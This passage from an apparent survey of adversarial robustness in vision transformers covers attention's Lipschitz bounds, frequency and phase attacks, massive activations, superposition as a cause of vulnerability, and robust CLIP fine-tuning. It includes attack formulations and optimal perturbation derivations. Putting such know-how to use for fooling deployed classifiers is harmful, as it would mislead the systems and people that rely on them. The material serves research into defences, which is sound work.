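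*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) uses local constants to examine differential attention, a design meant to suppress noise. Differential attention computes two attention maps and subtracts one from the other, $A_1 - \lambda A_2$, usually starting from $\lambda = 0.8$. At that value, the subtraction leaves a fifth of the change if a perturbation shifts both maps equally in the same direction, but 1.8 times the change in one map if it shifts them equally in opposite directions. In the paper's tests, models with differential attention had higher local constants than standard models, and attacks succeeded on them at least as often, though the gap was narrow on ImageNet.

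They also found that deeper stacks of these layers resisted small perturbations better, and derived a depth beyond which differential attention should be the more robust design. The derivation doesn't work as stated, because it compares two bounds of the form $a^D$ and $b^D$, where $D$ is the number of layers, and these never cross at a depth above zero unless $a = b$. The greater robustness of the deeper stacks may have another cause.

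### Why standard attention has no finite constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that if tokens can be arbitrarily long, standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant at all. Their proof is easiest to follow when each token $x_i$ is a single number and the score between two tokens is $a\,x_i x_j$, with $a$ a fixed weight. If $x_i = 0$, all its scores are zero, it attends equally to all $N$ tokens, and its output is their average. The derivative of the output with respect to $x_i$ is then

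$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\text{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N) + \frac{1}{N}$$

The variance has no upper limit, so no constant bounds the amplification for every input. For example, take $a = 1$ and the tokens 0, 10 and −10. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 gives the second token 66% of the weight and moves the output from 0 to about 5.8. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, a step of only 0.01 moves the output by about 58, an amplification a hundred times as large. Each score is a product of two tokens, so a small change in one changes the score more when the other is large.

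A ViT never feeds its attention layers arbitrarily long tokens, because it normalises them first. In ViT-B/16, a normalised token has a length of $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ before the learned scale and shift. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for $n$ tokens no longer than $R$, the constant of one head is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n}$$

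where $V$ is the value matrix and $A$ the product of the key and query matrices, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. If both have a norm of 1, then 197 tokens of length 27.7 give a bound of about 37,000 for a single head. Normalisation therefore makes the constant finite but does not make it small. The formula also leaves out the normalisation itself, which divides by the token's standard deviation and so enlarges any change to a token whose numbers are nearly equal.

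The bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$, and Castin and colleagues constructed inputs on which the constant grows at that rate. Such growth can occur when most tokens attend to the same token. A change in that token's value then reaches nearly every output, so with 197 tokens the total change can be about $\sqrt{197} \approx 14$ times as long as the original. An attention-drawing sticker is designed to create this situation.

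On real text, the local constant in the language model BERT grew only as about $n^{1/4}$. If the same held in a ViT, halving the patch width, which quadruples the number of patches, would raise the constant by about 40% instead of doubling it. But Castin and colleagues measured sequences of at most 100 tokens, and in a trained GPT-2 the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still describes attention as having only local bounds, which grow with the number and size of the tokens. Some researchers have redesigned the attention layer so that its constant is bounded.

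### Fine patterns and coarse ones

Lipschitz constants measure how much a network can amplify a change, but give little information about what the change looks like. The change can be described by its spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies are gradual variations in brightness, and high frequencies are fine patterns such as texture and sharp edges. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks).

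Early studies concluded that ViTs rely less on high frequencies than convolutional networks do. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021), removing high frequencies from ordinary images hurt convolutional networks more, and removing low frequencies hurt ViTs more. Shao and colleagues filtered the attacks instead. They ran PGD, kept only some of the frequencies in the finished perturbation, and added what was left to the image. At a budget of 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels, accuracy was:

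| Model | No attack | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-B/16 on top of a ResNet | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50 | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

The perturbation's high frequencies did far less damage to the plain ViT than to the other two models. They still hurt it more than the low frequencies did, partly because the high-frequency filter let through 73% of all frequencies and the low-frequency filter only 2%. The table is therefore better for comparing models than bands. All three models failed when given the whole perturbation.

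Filtering a finished attack also understates what an attacker could do within one frequency band, because PGD optimised the perturbation as a whole. An attack designed for low frequencies from the start might do much better.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, therefore optimised frequencies directly. Their attacks change either the pixels, the magnitudes or the phases of an image, and minimise

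$$\lambda\,\|x'-x\|_2 - L(x', y)$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and a larger $\lambda$ forces a smaller change. The pixel attack was the strongest against ResNets, but the phase attack was the strongest against ordinary ViTs. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers withstood changes to pixels as well as the ResNets or better, and changes to phase or magnitude worse. This pattern disappeared when the average change was about one brightness level or less, so a ranking from weak attacks may not hold for stronger ones.

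The phase attack made mostly low-frequency changes to images when targeting the ViT and mostly high-frequency changes when targeting ResNet50. When Kim and colleagues restricted the attack to high frequencies, it became more effective against ResNet50 but much less effective against ViT-B. The unrestricted attack worked best against ViT-B.

To see how much each model relies on phase, they combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B gave 33.9% of these hybrids the label of the image that supplied the phases, while ResNet50 did so for only 2.0%. Almost none got the label of the image that supplied the magnitudes. Another of their tests is less informative because it cut every magnitude by the same 90%, which only makes the picture darker. ViT-B kept 85.6% accuracy on these images, which they take as a sign that magnitude matters little.

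Training also affects which attack a model is more vulnerable to. DeiT-S, which was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, was more vulnerable to the pixel attack than to the phase attack, like the ResNets. A version trained without that imitation was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers.

Later work agrees only in part. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked small images at 8/255 and then blurred them to different degrees. Even when only low frequencies remained, ViTs did 10 to 20 points worse on attacked images than on clean ones, while convolutional networks did almost equally well on both. But *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that CLIP's image vectors moved most when the perturbation lay in the middle and high frequencies, and that low-frequency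 changes below 4/255 had little effect. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) confined PGD to one frequency band at a time on models that process both images and text, and at 8/255 the attack worked well in either band. Removing fine patterns from the input is therefore not a dependable defence for a ViT.

*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) shows that attention acts as a low-pass filter, because averaging tokens removes the differences between them. Residual connections and feed-forward layers slow this down but do not reverse it. This result doesn't show that ViTs are safe from fine pixel patterns, because the filter works across tokens, not pixels. If an attacker adds the same fine checkerboard to all 196 patches, every token changes by the same vector. This high-frequency pixel pattern therefore has the lowest possible frequency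 across tokens, and attention passes it on in full. However, models trained to resist attack do learn to filter out fine patterns.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Activation size may also affect how a network responds to small changes. In many transformers, a few activations in the residual stream grow far larger than the rest. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work on language models usually found fewer than ten of these massive activations. They appear in early layers, stay at fixed positions until shortly before the output, and hardly depend on the input. Replacing them with their average value changes little, but setting them to zero does serious damage.

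Massive activations also help create attention sinks, tokens that receive nearly all the attention weight in many heads. A token with a massive activation can have a key that scores highly with almost any query. This may help when attending to the other tokens would add nothing useful.

A sink has two opposite effects on sensitivity, both of which appear in the bound from *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*:

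$$\|J\| \le \|W_V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|M_i\|\right), \qquad \|M_i\| \le p_1(1-p_1+p_2)$$

Here $X$ is the matrix of tokens, $P$ is the matrix of attention weights, $M_i$ is the derivative of the softmax for token $i$, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are that token's two largest weights. If a sink has 99% of the weight and the next token has 0.5%, $\|M_i\|$ is at most 0.015, so the weights are hard to change. But if all 197 tokens attend to the same sink, $\|P\|$ rises to about 14, because any change in the sink's value affects all of them. A sink should therefore help only if the attacker can't easily alter the sink token. In a ViT-L, the estimate of $\|M_i\|$ was on average within 3.5% of the true value on 1,000 ImageNet images. Training that reduced these norms improved robustness on small image datasets.

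Fahradyan and colleagues propose a different benefit, which concerns the feed-forward layers. They analyse networks with ReLU, a simpler function than GELU that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches on or off where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. This boundary is a flat surface, and its distance from a representation $x$ is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|}$$

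The network responds exactly linearly to any perturbation that crosses no boundary. To count the boundaries near an image, researchers place 24 points around it, two along each of twelve perpendicular directions, and run them through the network. The local complexity is the number of neurons that are on for some of these points and off for others. In earlier experiments, it fell long after test accuracy had levelled off, and robust accuracy rose at the same time. This fall is called region migration because the boundaries move away from the training images.

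By the paper's proposition, one sufficiently large activation keeps a representation away from every boundary in a layer. The activation must be much larger than the rest of the representation combined, and every neuron's weight on it must be large enough that the rest cannot cancel it. Then $w \cdot x$ is far from zero for every neuron. For example, if a neuron has a weight of 0.5 on the large activation, other weights of total length 1 and a bias of 0.2, an activation of 14.5 keeps the representation at least 5 from the neuron's boundary, provided the rest of the representation is at most a tenth as long as the activation. A theorem extends this to a whole residual network, but the perturbation may grow from layer to layer, so the required activation rises exponentially with depth.

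To test the idea, Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest activations in a ViT-Tiny to zero. They used AutoAttack at a budget of 0.0025, less than one brightness level, and counted how many predictions stayed the same, whether or not they were right:

| Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
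| Four largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| Four at random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |

Zeroing the four largest activations brought the boundaries closer and made the predictions much less stable, while zeroing four at random had little effect. In a larger ViT-Small, the massive activations were in the CLS token, which fits the theory because the model predicts the label from this token.

The evidence that massive activations cause robustness is still weak. Clean accuracy fell by 12.5 points, and a damaged network may be less sure of its answers, so small perturbations change them. In a small language model, the same intervention reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0% and the share of unchanged predictions from 59.4% to 2.0%, which fits this explanation. The vision models were small and classified only ten kinds of object. The percentages in the first two rows are exact multiples of 1/128,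 which suggests a test on about 128 images.

The proof doesn't carry over to a standard ViT, because it leaves out attention and layer normalisation. A feed-forward layer in a ViT receives normalised tokens, so even if one number in the residual stream reaches 2,000, it enters the layer as at most 27.7 before the learned scaling. It therefore cannot push the boundaries arbitrarily far away. GELU also has no sharp boundaries. Even in a ReLU network, distant boundaries make the response linear but not necessarily flat, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear function with a steep slope is easy to attack.

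A fairer control would zero other activations until clean accuracy also fell to about 59%, then compare how many predictions survived the attack. If the numbers were similar, the loss of stability would come from general damage to the network, and massive activations would have no special role.

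## Testing whether overlapping features are to blame

Lipschitz constants don't explain why a network is sensitive in some directions and not in others. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features' directions overlap. A feature here is a property of the input, such as fur or a curved edge, that the network represents as a direction in its activations. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ on some image and its direction $v_i$ has length 1, the layer's activations $h$ and the value that a later layer reads for feature $j$ are

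$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The last sum is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other features. It is zero if all feature directions are at right angles to each other, but a 768-dimensional space can contain at most 768 such directions.

### What an attacker gains from overlap

On ordinary inputs, interference usually does little harm. A space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles, and most features are absent from most images. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in tiny networks that compress a list of features $x$ and then restore it:

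$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. A negative bias $b$ lets the ReLU remove small amounts of interference. One network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When all five were always present, it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

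An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once, a combination that natural inputs rarely contain. Before the bias and the ReLU, each restored value is a weighted sum of the inputs. Without overlap, the weights for the first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and an attacker can change its value only through its own input. When the features form a regular pentagon, the weights are (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). An attacker limited to a change of fixed Euclidean length does best by changing the inputs in proportion to these weights. This moves the value by 1.58 times that length. The factor 1.58 is the length of the weight vector, and it equals the square root of the number of features per dimension, 2.5. In general, for $n$ directions of length 1 spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, overlap increases the attacker's largest effect by a factor of $\sqrt{n/m}$.

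The experiments fit this calculation. Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They derived the attacks analytically because gradient attacks had trouble when nearly all ReLUs were at zero, a case of gradient masking. They declined to estimate how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

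The classification head of ViT-B/16, a standard ViT, has 1,000 class directions in 768 dimensions. If they were evenly spread, overlap would, by the formula, increase the attacker's effect by only 14%, although classes that look alike may overlap more than they have to. The layers before the head could hold far more features. One SAE for a ViT of the same width has a dictionary of 49,152 features. If all of these were real and evenly spread, overlap would multiply the attacker's effect by 8. That is at best a rough upper estimate, since researchers choose the dictionary size and an attacker who alters pixels can't set every feature separately. But if superposition is a major cause of failure in ordinary ViTs, most of the harmful overlap is probably among features inside the network, which have no labels and are hard to measure.

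### An attack through unrelated classes

Stevinson and colleagues chose the classification head for their experiments because its features are known. Each row $w_c$ of its weight matrix is the direction that represents evidence for class $c$. They began with an artificial task in which the input contains several evidence values for each class, most of them zero, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. This rule let them recompute the correct label after every attack, which can't be done for photographs. The network compresses the input $x$ into $h = W_e x$, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and then computes the scores $z_c = w_c \cdot h$.

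Suppose an attacker wants to turn class $j$ into class $k$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the difference between their scores by

$$\Delta(z_k - z_j) = (w_k - w_j)\cdot W_e\,\delta = \left(W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)\right)\cdot\delta$$

A dot product with a vector of fixed length is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the best perturbation is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

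The difference $w_k - w_j$ is the direction the activations have to move, and the transposed encoder $W_e^{\top}$ converts it into changes to the input. In the trained networks, the encoder's direction for a class's evidence nearly matched the head's direction for that class. The attack therefore changes the evidence for class $i$ in proportion to $w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$. If all class directions are at right angles, this product is zero for every class except $j$ and $k$. If they overlap, the attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes.

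A small example has four classes in two dimensions. The attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2, so the direction is $w_2 - w_1 = (-1, 1)$ and the best perturbation is proportional to (−1, 1, 1, −1):

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Evidence before the attack | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Score before the attack | 1 | 0.55 | −1 | −0.55 |
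| Perturbation | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Score after the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 | −0.76 | −0.79 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence after the attack, 0.88 against 0.82 for class 2, so the true label has not changed. But the network predicts class 2, which scores 0.79 against 0.76 for class 1. Classes 1 and 3 have opposite directions, so adding 0.12 to the evidence for class 3 lowers the score of class 1 by 0.12. Removing evidence for class 4 raises the score of class 2 in the same way.

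The attack depends entirely on these two bystanders. An attacker who could alter only the evidence for classes 1 and 2 would have to shift each by more than 0.225 to change the network's answer. At that point, the evidence would be 0.925 for class 2 and 0.775 for class 1, so the new answer would be correct. In a network with four dimensions, each class could have a direction at right angles to the others, so every score would equal the evidence for its class. The network would then change its answer only when the true label changed.

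### Results on the artificial task

In networks with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, PGD's perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the formula's prediction. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.92, and random directions scored about zero. Adding a ReLU to the output made almost no difference. Square Attack's perturbations had a similarity of 0.55 in the largest network.

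These similarities are weaker evidence for superposition than they appear. In a linear network, $W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$ is the gradient of the score difference, which is the same at every input. PGD follows gradients, so it should find nearly this direction whether or not the classes overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that the formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

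The tests in which Stevinson and colleagues changed the overlap are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without changing the true label. They also forced a single class direction to stay at right angles to all the others while the rest still overlapped. Attacks between the overlapping classes then left the evidence for the separate class alone. Finally, they varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2:

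| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, robust accuracy is below 100% even though no attack succeeded in the separate test. This may be because robust accuracy also counts ordinary errors and perturbations that change the true class as failures.

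Accuracy falls steeply along each row, but so does the chance of guessing correctly, because every step to the right adds classes. The number of classes can't explain the whole fall, because accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. Those two networks also differ in width, however, which could also affect accuracy. Shi and colleagues raise the same concern about the test with as many dimensions as classes, which removes overlap by widening the layer relative to the number of classes. This kind of confound is hard to avoid, because a layer of fixed width can't keep all its features at right angles when it has to represent more features than it has dimensions.

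Superposition also offers an explanation of why an attack on one model often fools another. If someone rotates all the directions in a network, encoder and head together, the angles between them stay the same, and so does the best perturbation. Two networks should therefore share attacks if they arrange their features at similar angles. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tended to occur together in the training data:

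- When inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When the classes came in pairs whose inputs occurred together, 33% transferred.
- When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

The superposition account is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, in which the same attacks fool different models because the models learn the same fragile patterns. In both accounts, attacks transfer because the models' training data is similar, and superposition adds a possible mechanism inside the network.

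The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. Suppose two networks both have class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1), but class 3 lies at 45 degrees between them in one network and at (1, −1)/√2 in the other. In the first network, an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3, because class 3 overlaps equally with both classes and the two effects cancel. In the second, the same attack reduces the evidence for class 3 by more than it changes the evidence for either of the other classes.

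### Vision transformers with a narrow last layer

To see whether this carries over to images, Stevinson and colleagues trained small ViTs from scratch, with 12 blocks and tokens of 384 numbers. They inserted a layer with only a few dimensions before the classification head. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this layer had between two and ten dimensions.

They compared two profiles of each successful attack from a source class $s$ to a target class $t$:

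$$r_c = w_c\cdot(w_t - w_s), \qquad a_c = \nabla_x z_c \cdot \delta$$

The first is the overlap between class $c$ and the attack direction, computed from the head's weights alone. The second estimates how far the actual pixel change moves the score of class $c$. They calculated the correlation between the two over all classes except $s$ and $t$, whose values are largely determined by the attack's aim. In one attack that changed the prediction from truck to car, the perturbation also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score, as the overlaps in the head predicted.

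The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255. Average overlap is the mean size of the cosine similarity between two class directions:

| Dimensions in the last layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between the profiles | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clean accuracy | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy with noise, blur and similar damage | 50.2% | 66.5% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
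| Accuracy under PGD | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell on harder datasets as the last layer widened, but less sharply. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34. The effect is not specific to transformers. On CIFAR-10, the correlation also fell in a convolutional ResNet-50, from 0.80 to 0.33, and in MLP-Mixer, a network that mixes information across patches without attention.

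The correlation describes the shape of an attack, and part of its fall follows from geometry. For a small perturbation, $a_c$ is the dot product of $w_c$ with the shift that the attack causes in the narrow layer. The other profile, $r_c$, replaces this shift with the ideal one, $w_t - w_s$. In two dimensions, the actual and ideal shifts can't differ much. In ten dimensions, the class directions can be equally far apart, with a cosine similarity of −1/9 between any two. The average overlap is then 0.11, almost exactly what the networks had. If the class vectors also have equal lengths, every other class overlaps equally with $s$ and $t$, so $r_c$ is zero for all of them and the correlation has almost nothing to measure.

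The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against overlap in the head being the main cause. From the narrowest layer to the widest, overlap fell by a factor of five, but accuracy under PGD rose by only 2.3 points, and the share of its correct labels that a network kept under attack fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude from these figures that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of a weak network, because accuracy on noisy and blurred images rises with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack stays low. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that reducing overlap makes a ViT safer. Overlap earlier in the network may have kept all four versions vulnerable. Accuracy under attack was also so low in all of them that a budget smaller than 2/255 might have revealed differences that this test could not.

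Overlap can arise without an artificially narrow layer. Weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small, also reduces the number of dimensions a network uses. Stevinson and colleagues counted how many directions accounted for 95% of the variation in a 384-dimensional representation. As they raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, this number fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation between the profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may make networks more vulnerable by accident. However, the higher correlation shows only that attacks made more use of other classes, not that more attacks succeeded.

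When Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B already trained on ImageNet, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Its class directions were roughly evenly spaced, but their order varied with the random start, so the networks no longer had the similarity that would explain why attacks transfer between them. Most people who use a ViT start with a pre-trained one, so findings from small networks trained from scratch may not apply to them. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to create adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and they expect other causes to dominate in networks with spare capacity.

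### Whether robust networks have less overlap

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested whether overlap makes networks vulnerable and whether training networks on attacks reduces overlap. They used toy models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They first varied how often the features were present, which controls how many features a model stores. Models that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for the attacks used by Elhage and colleagues. Changing the frequency of the features also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis expect this to understate the effect.

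Gorton and Lewis then trained new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same feature frequency, these models stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair of models they compared closely, the average overlap was about half as large. So in toy models, changing superposition affects robustness, and adversarial training reduces superposition. But the number of features per dimension does not fully explain vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs with opposite directions, and adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their number of features. Gorton and Lewis think that some arrangements are easier to attack than others.

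Removing superposition altogether is difficult even at this scale. Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced superposition in their models but eliminated it only when the perturbations were 80% as large as the input.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) examined which features adversarial training removes. The toy data contained 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The weak features stood for the fragile patterns of Ilyas and colleagues. At all four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features, while the ordinary model dropped none at two of those levels. This connects the two explanations, but the data almost guarantee the result. The attack budget was a tenth of the average length of the input, or about 1 when each feature is present 10% of the time. No weak feature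 is larger than 0.2, so the attacker could overwrite any of them completely. Elimadi also restricted the experiment to sparsity levels at which adversarial training reliably removed more features than ordinary training.

In real networks, nobody knows the true features, so researchers have to measure their overlap indirectly. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on four versions of the convolutional network ResNet18, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at increasing budgets. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and say they have no other hypothesis for what would lower the error. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail in the image. Its activations would then vary in fewer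 ways and be easier to reconstruct, however much the features overlap. The experiment also tests only whether making a network more robust reduces superposition, because they had no way of changing superposition in a real network to test the reverse.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They also start from an SAE, but calculate the share $p_i$ of the total activation that each SAE feature accounts for, and from these shares an effective number of features:

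$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activation and the other three for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. The researchers divide $F$ by the number of neurons and count anything above 1 as superposition.

In small networks that had to distinguish two classes, adversarial training increased $F$ to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, $F$ fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and increased up to fourfold in the late ones. When Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width, the increase in the late layers disappeared. They conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it has to drop some.

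This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to learn the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and so had less capacity to spare. But the two studies also used different measures. $F$ depends on how evenly activation is spread over the SAE's features, not on the angles between them, so it can rise without the features interfering more. It also varies with the SAE's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way. Bereska and colleagues did not test ViTs. Shi and colleagues conclude from this literature that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved how often this happens in deep networks or whether shared directions are necessary for vulnerability.

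### What attacks do to SAE features

If attacks work by activating many overlapping features, an attacked image should have more active SAE features than a clean one. Gorton and Lewis found this in the ordinary ResNet18 under PGD, most clearly in the last stage. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues hardly changed the average number in that stage (126 to 128), but raised it from 36 to 46 in the first layer. However, the extra features may not overlap. Attacked images differ from the SAE's training data, so more features may activate simply because none matches the new activations well. Comparing attacked images with images altered by equally large random noise would help to separate these explanations.

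Stevinson and colleagues included random noise when they examined a CLIP ViT-B/32, using the SAEs with 49,152 features mentioned above. They made 10,000 successful attacks at a budget of 0.02, about 5/255. They then replaced the activations of one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the network continue from there:

| Accuracy with the SAE inserted at | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
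|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Images with random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Attacked images | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

Without the SAE, accuracy was 100% on these clean images, 98% on noisy ones and 0% on attacked ones. The reconstructions up to layer 8 therefore preserved nearly everything the network needed to classify clean images, and they also preserved enough of the attack to change the label. This helps anyone tracing a pixel attack with SAEs, because that part of the attack passes through the features and is not lost in the reconstruction error. At layer 11, the SAE restored the label of 11% of attacked images, but it also caused errors on 14% of clean ones.

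The rest of this analysis is preliminary. It compares how many features are active on clean, attacked and noisy images, how strongly those features respond, and how many of them the images share. It does not measure the angles between the features that an attack activates or test which of those features change the label.

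## Comparing ordinary models with models trained to resist attack

Adversarial training makes a ViT harder to fool, so comparing ordinary and adversarially trained models might show what has to change inside the network. The comparison is cleanest when the robust model is a fine-tuned copy of the ordinary one, because any difference between their layers then comes from the fine-tuning. Much of this work uses CLIP, because robust copies of its image network are publicly available.

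### Two robust copies of CLIP

The best-known copies are TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, and FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed as an improvement. Both fine-tune the image network on attacked ImageNet photographs and leave the text network alone, but they minimise different losses:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,t_k)}}, \qquad L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|^2$$

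Here $z$ is the attacked version of image $x$, $\phi$ is the image network being trained, $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original CLIP image network, and $t_k$ is the text network's vector for the caption of class $k$. TeCoA trains the image network to match an attacked image with the correct one of ImageNet's 1,000 class captions. FARE uses no labels or captions. It trains the network to give the attacked image a vector close to the one the original CLIP gives the clean image.

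Schlarmann and colleagues see two weaknesses in TeCoA. Its loss covers only the ImageNet captions, so fine-tuning can distort the vectors of images from other classes. The loss also depends only on the direction of an image's vector, so the length can drift, which harms larger models built on CLIP that use the vector without normalizing its length. FARE avoids the second problem and reduces the first. Training FARE takes two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

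The table shows the accuracy of the versions trained at 4/255, averaged over 13 datasets that neither had seen during fine-tuning. The attacks were two of the four that make up AutoAttack.

| Image network (ViT-L/14) | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

On ImageNet itself, TeCoA was more accurate than FARE against perturbations of 4/255, at 44.3% compared with 33.3%. Both robust models lose a large part of their accuracy under attacks of this size.

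### Comparing layers and exchanging them

Cosine similarity works for two runs of the same model, but two models can represent the same information along different directions. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gets round this by comparing relations between images. Researchers run $n$ images through both models and, for one layer of each, make an $n \times n$ table of the dot products between the images' vectors. With $K$ and $L$ as the two tables and $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ as the matrix that subtracts averages,

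$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(KHKH)\;\text{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two centred tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 if both layers arrange the images in the same way, and it doesn't change if all the vectors in a layer are rotated together or scaled by the same factor. Like cosine similarity, it doesn't measure whether a difference matters for the label.

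Module swapping is closer to an experiment. Researchers replace one part of the ordinary model with the same part of the robust copy and measure clean and robust accuracy. They then replace the next part as well, and so on to the last layer. This is possible because both models started from the same weights, so later layers can usually still use the replaced part's output.

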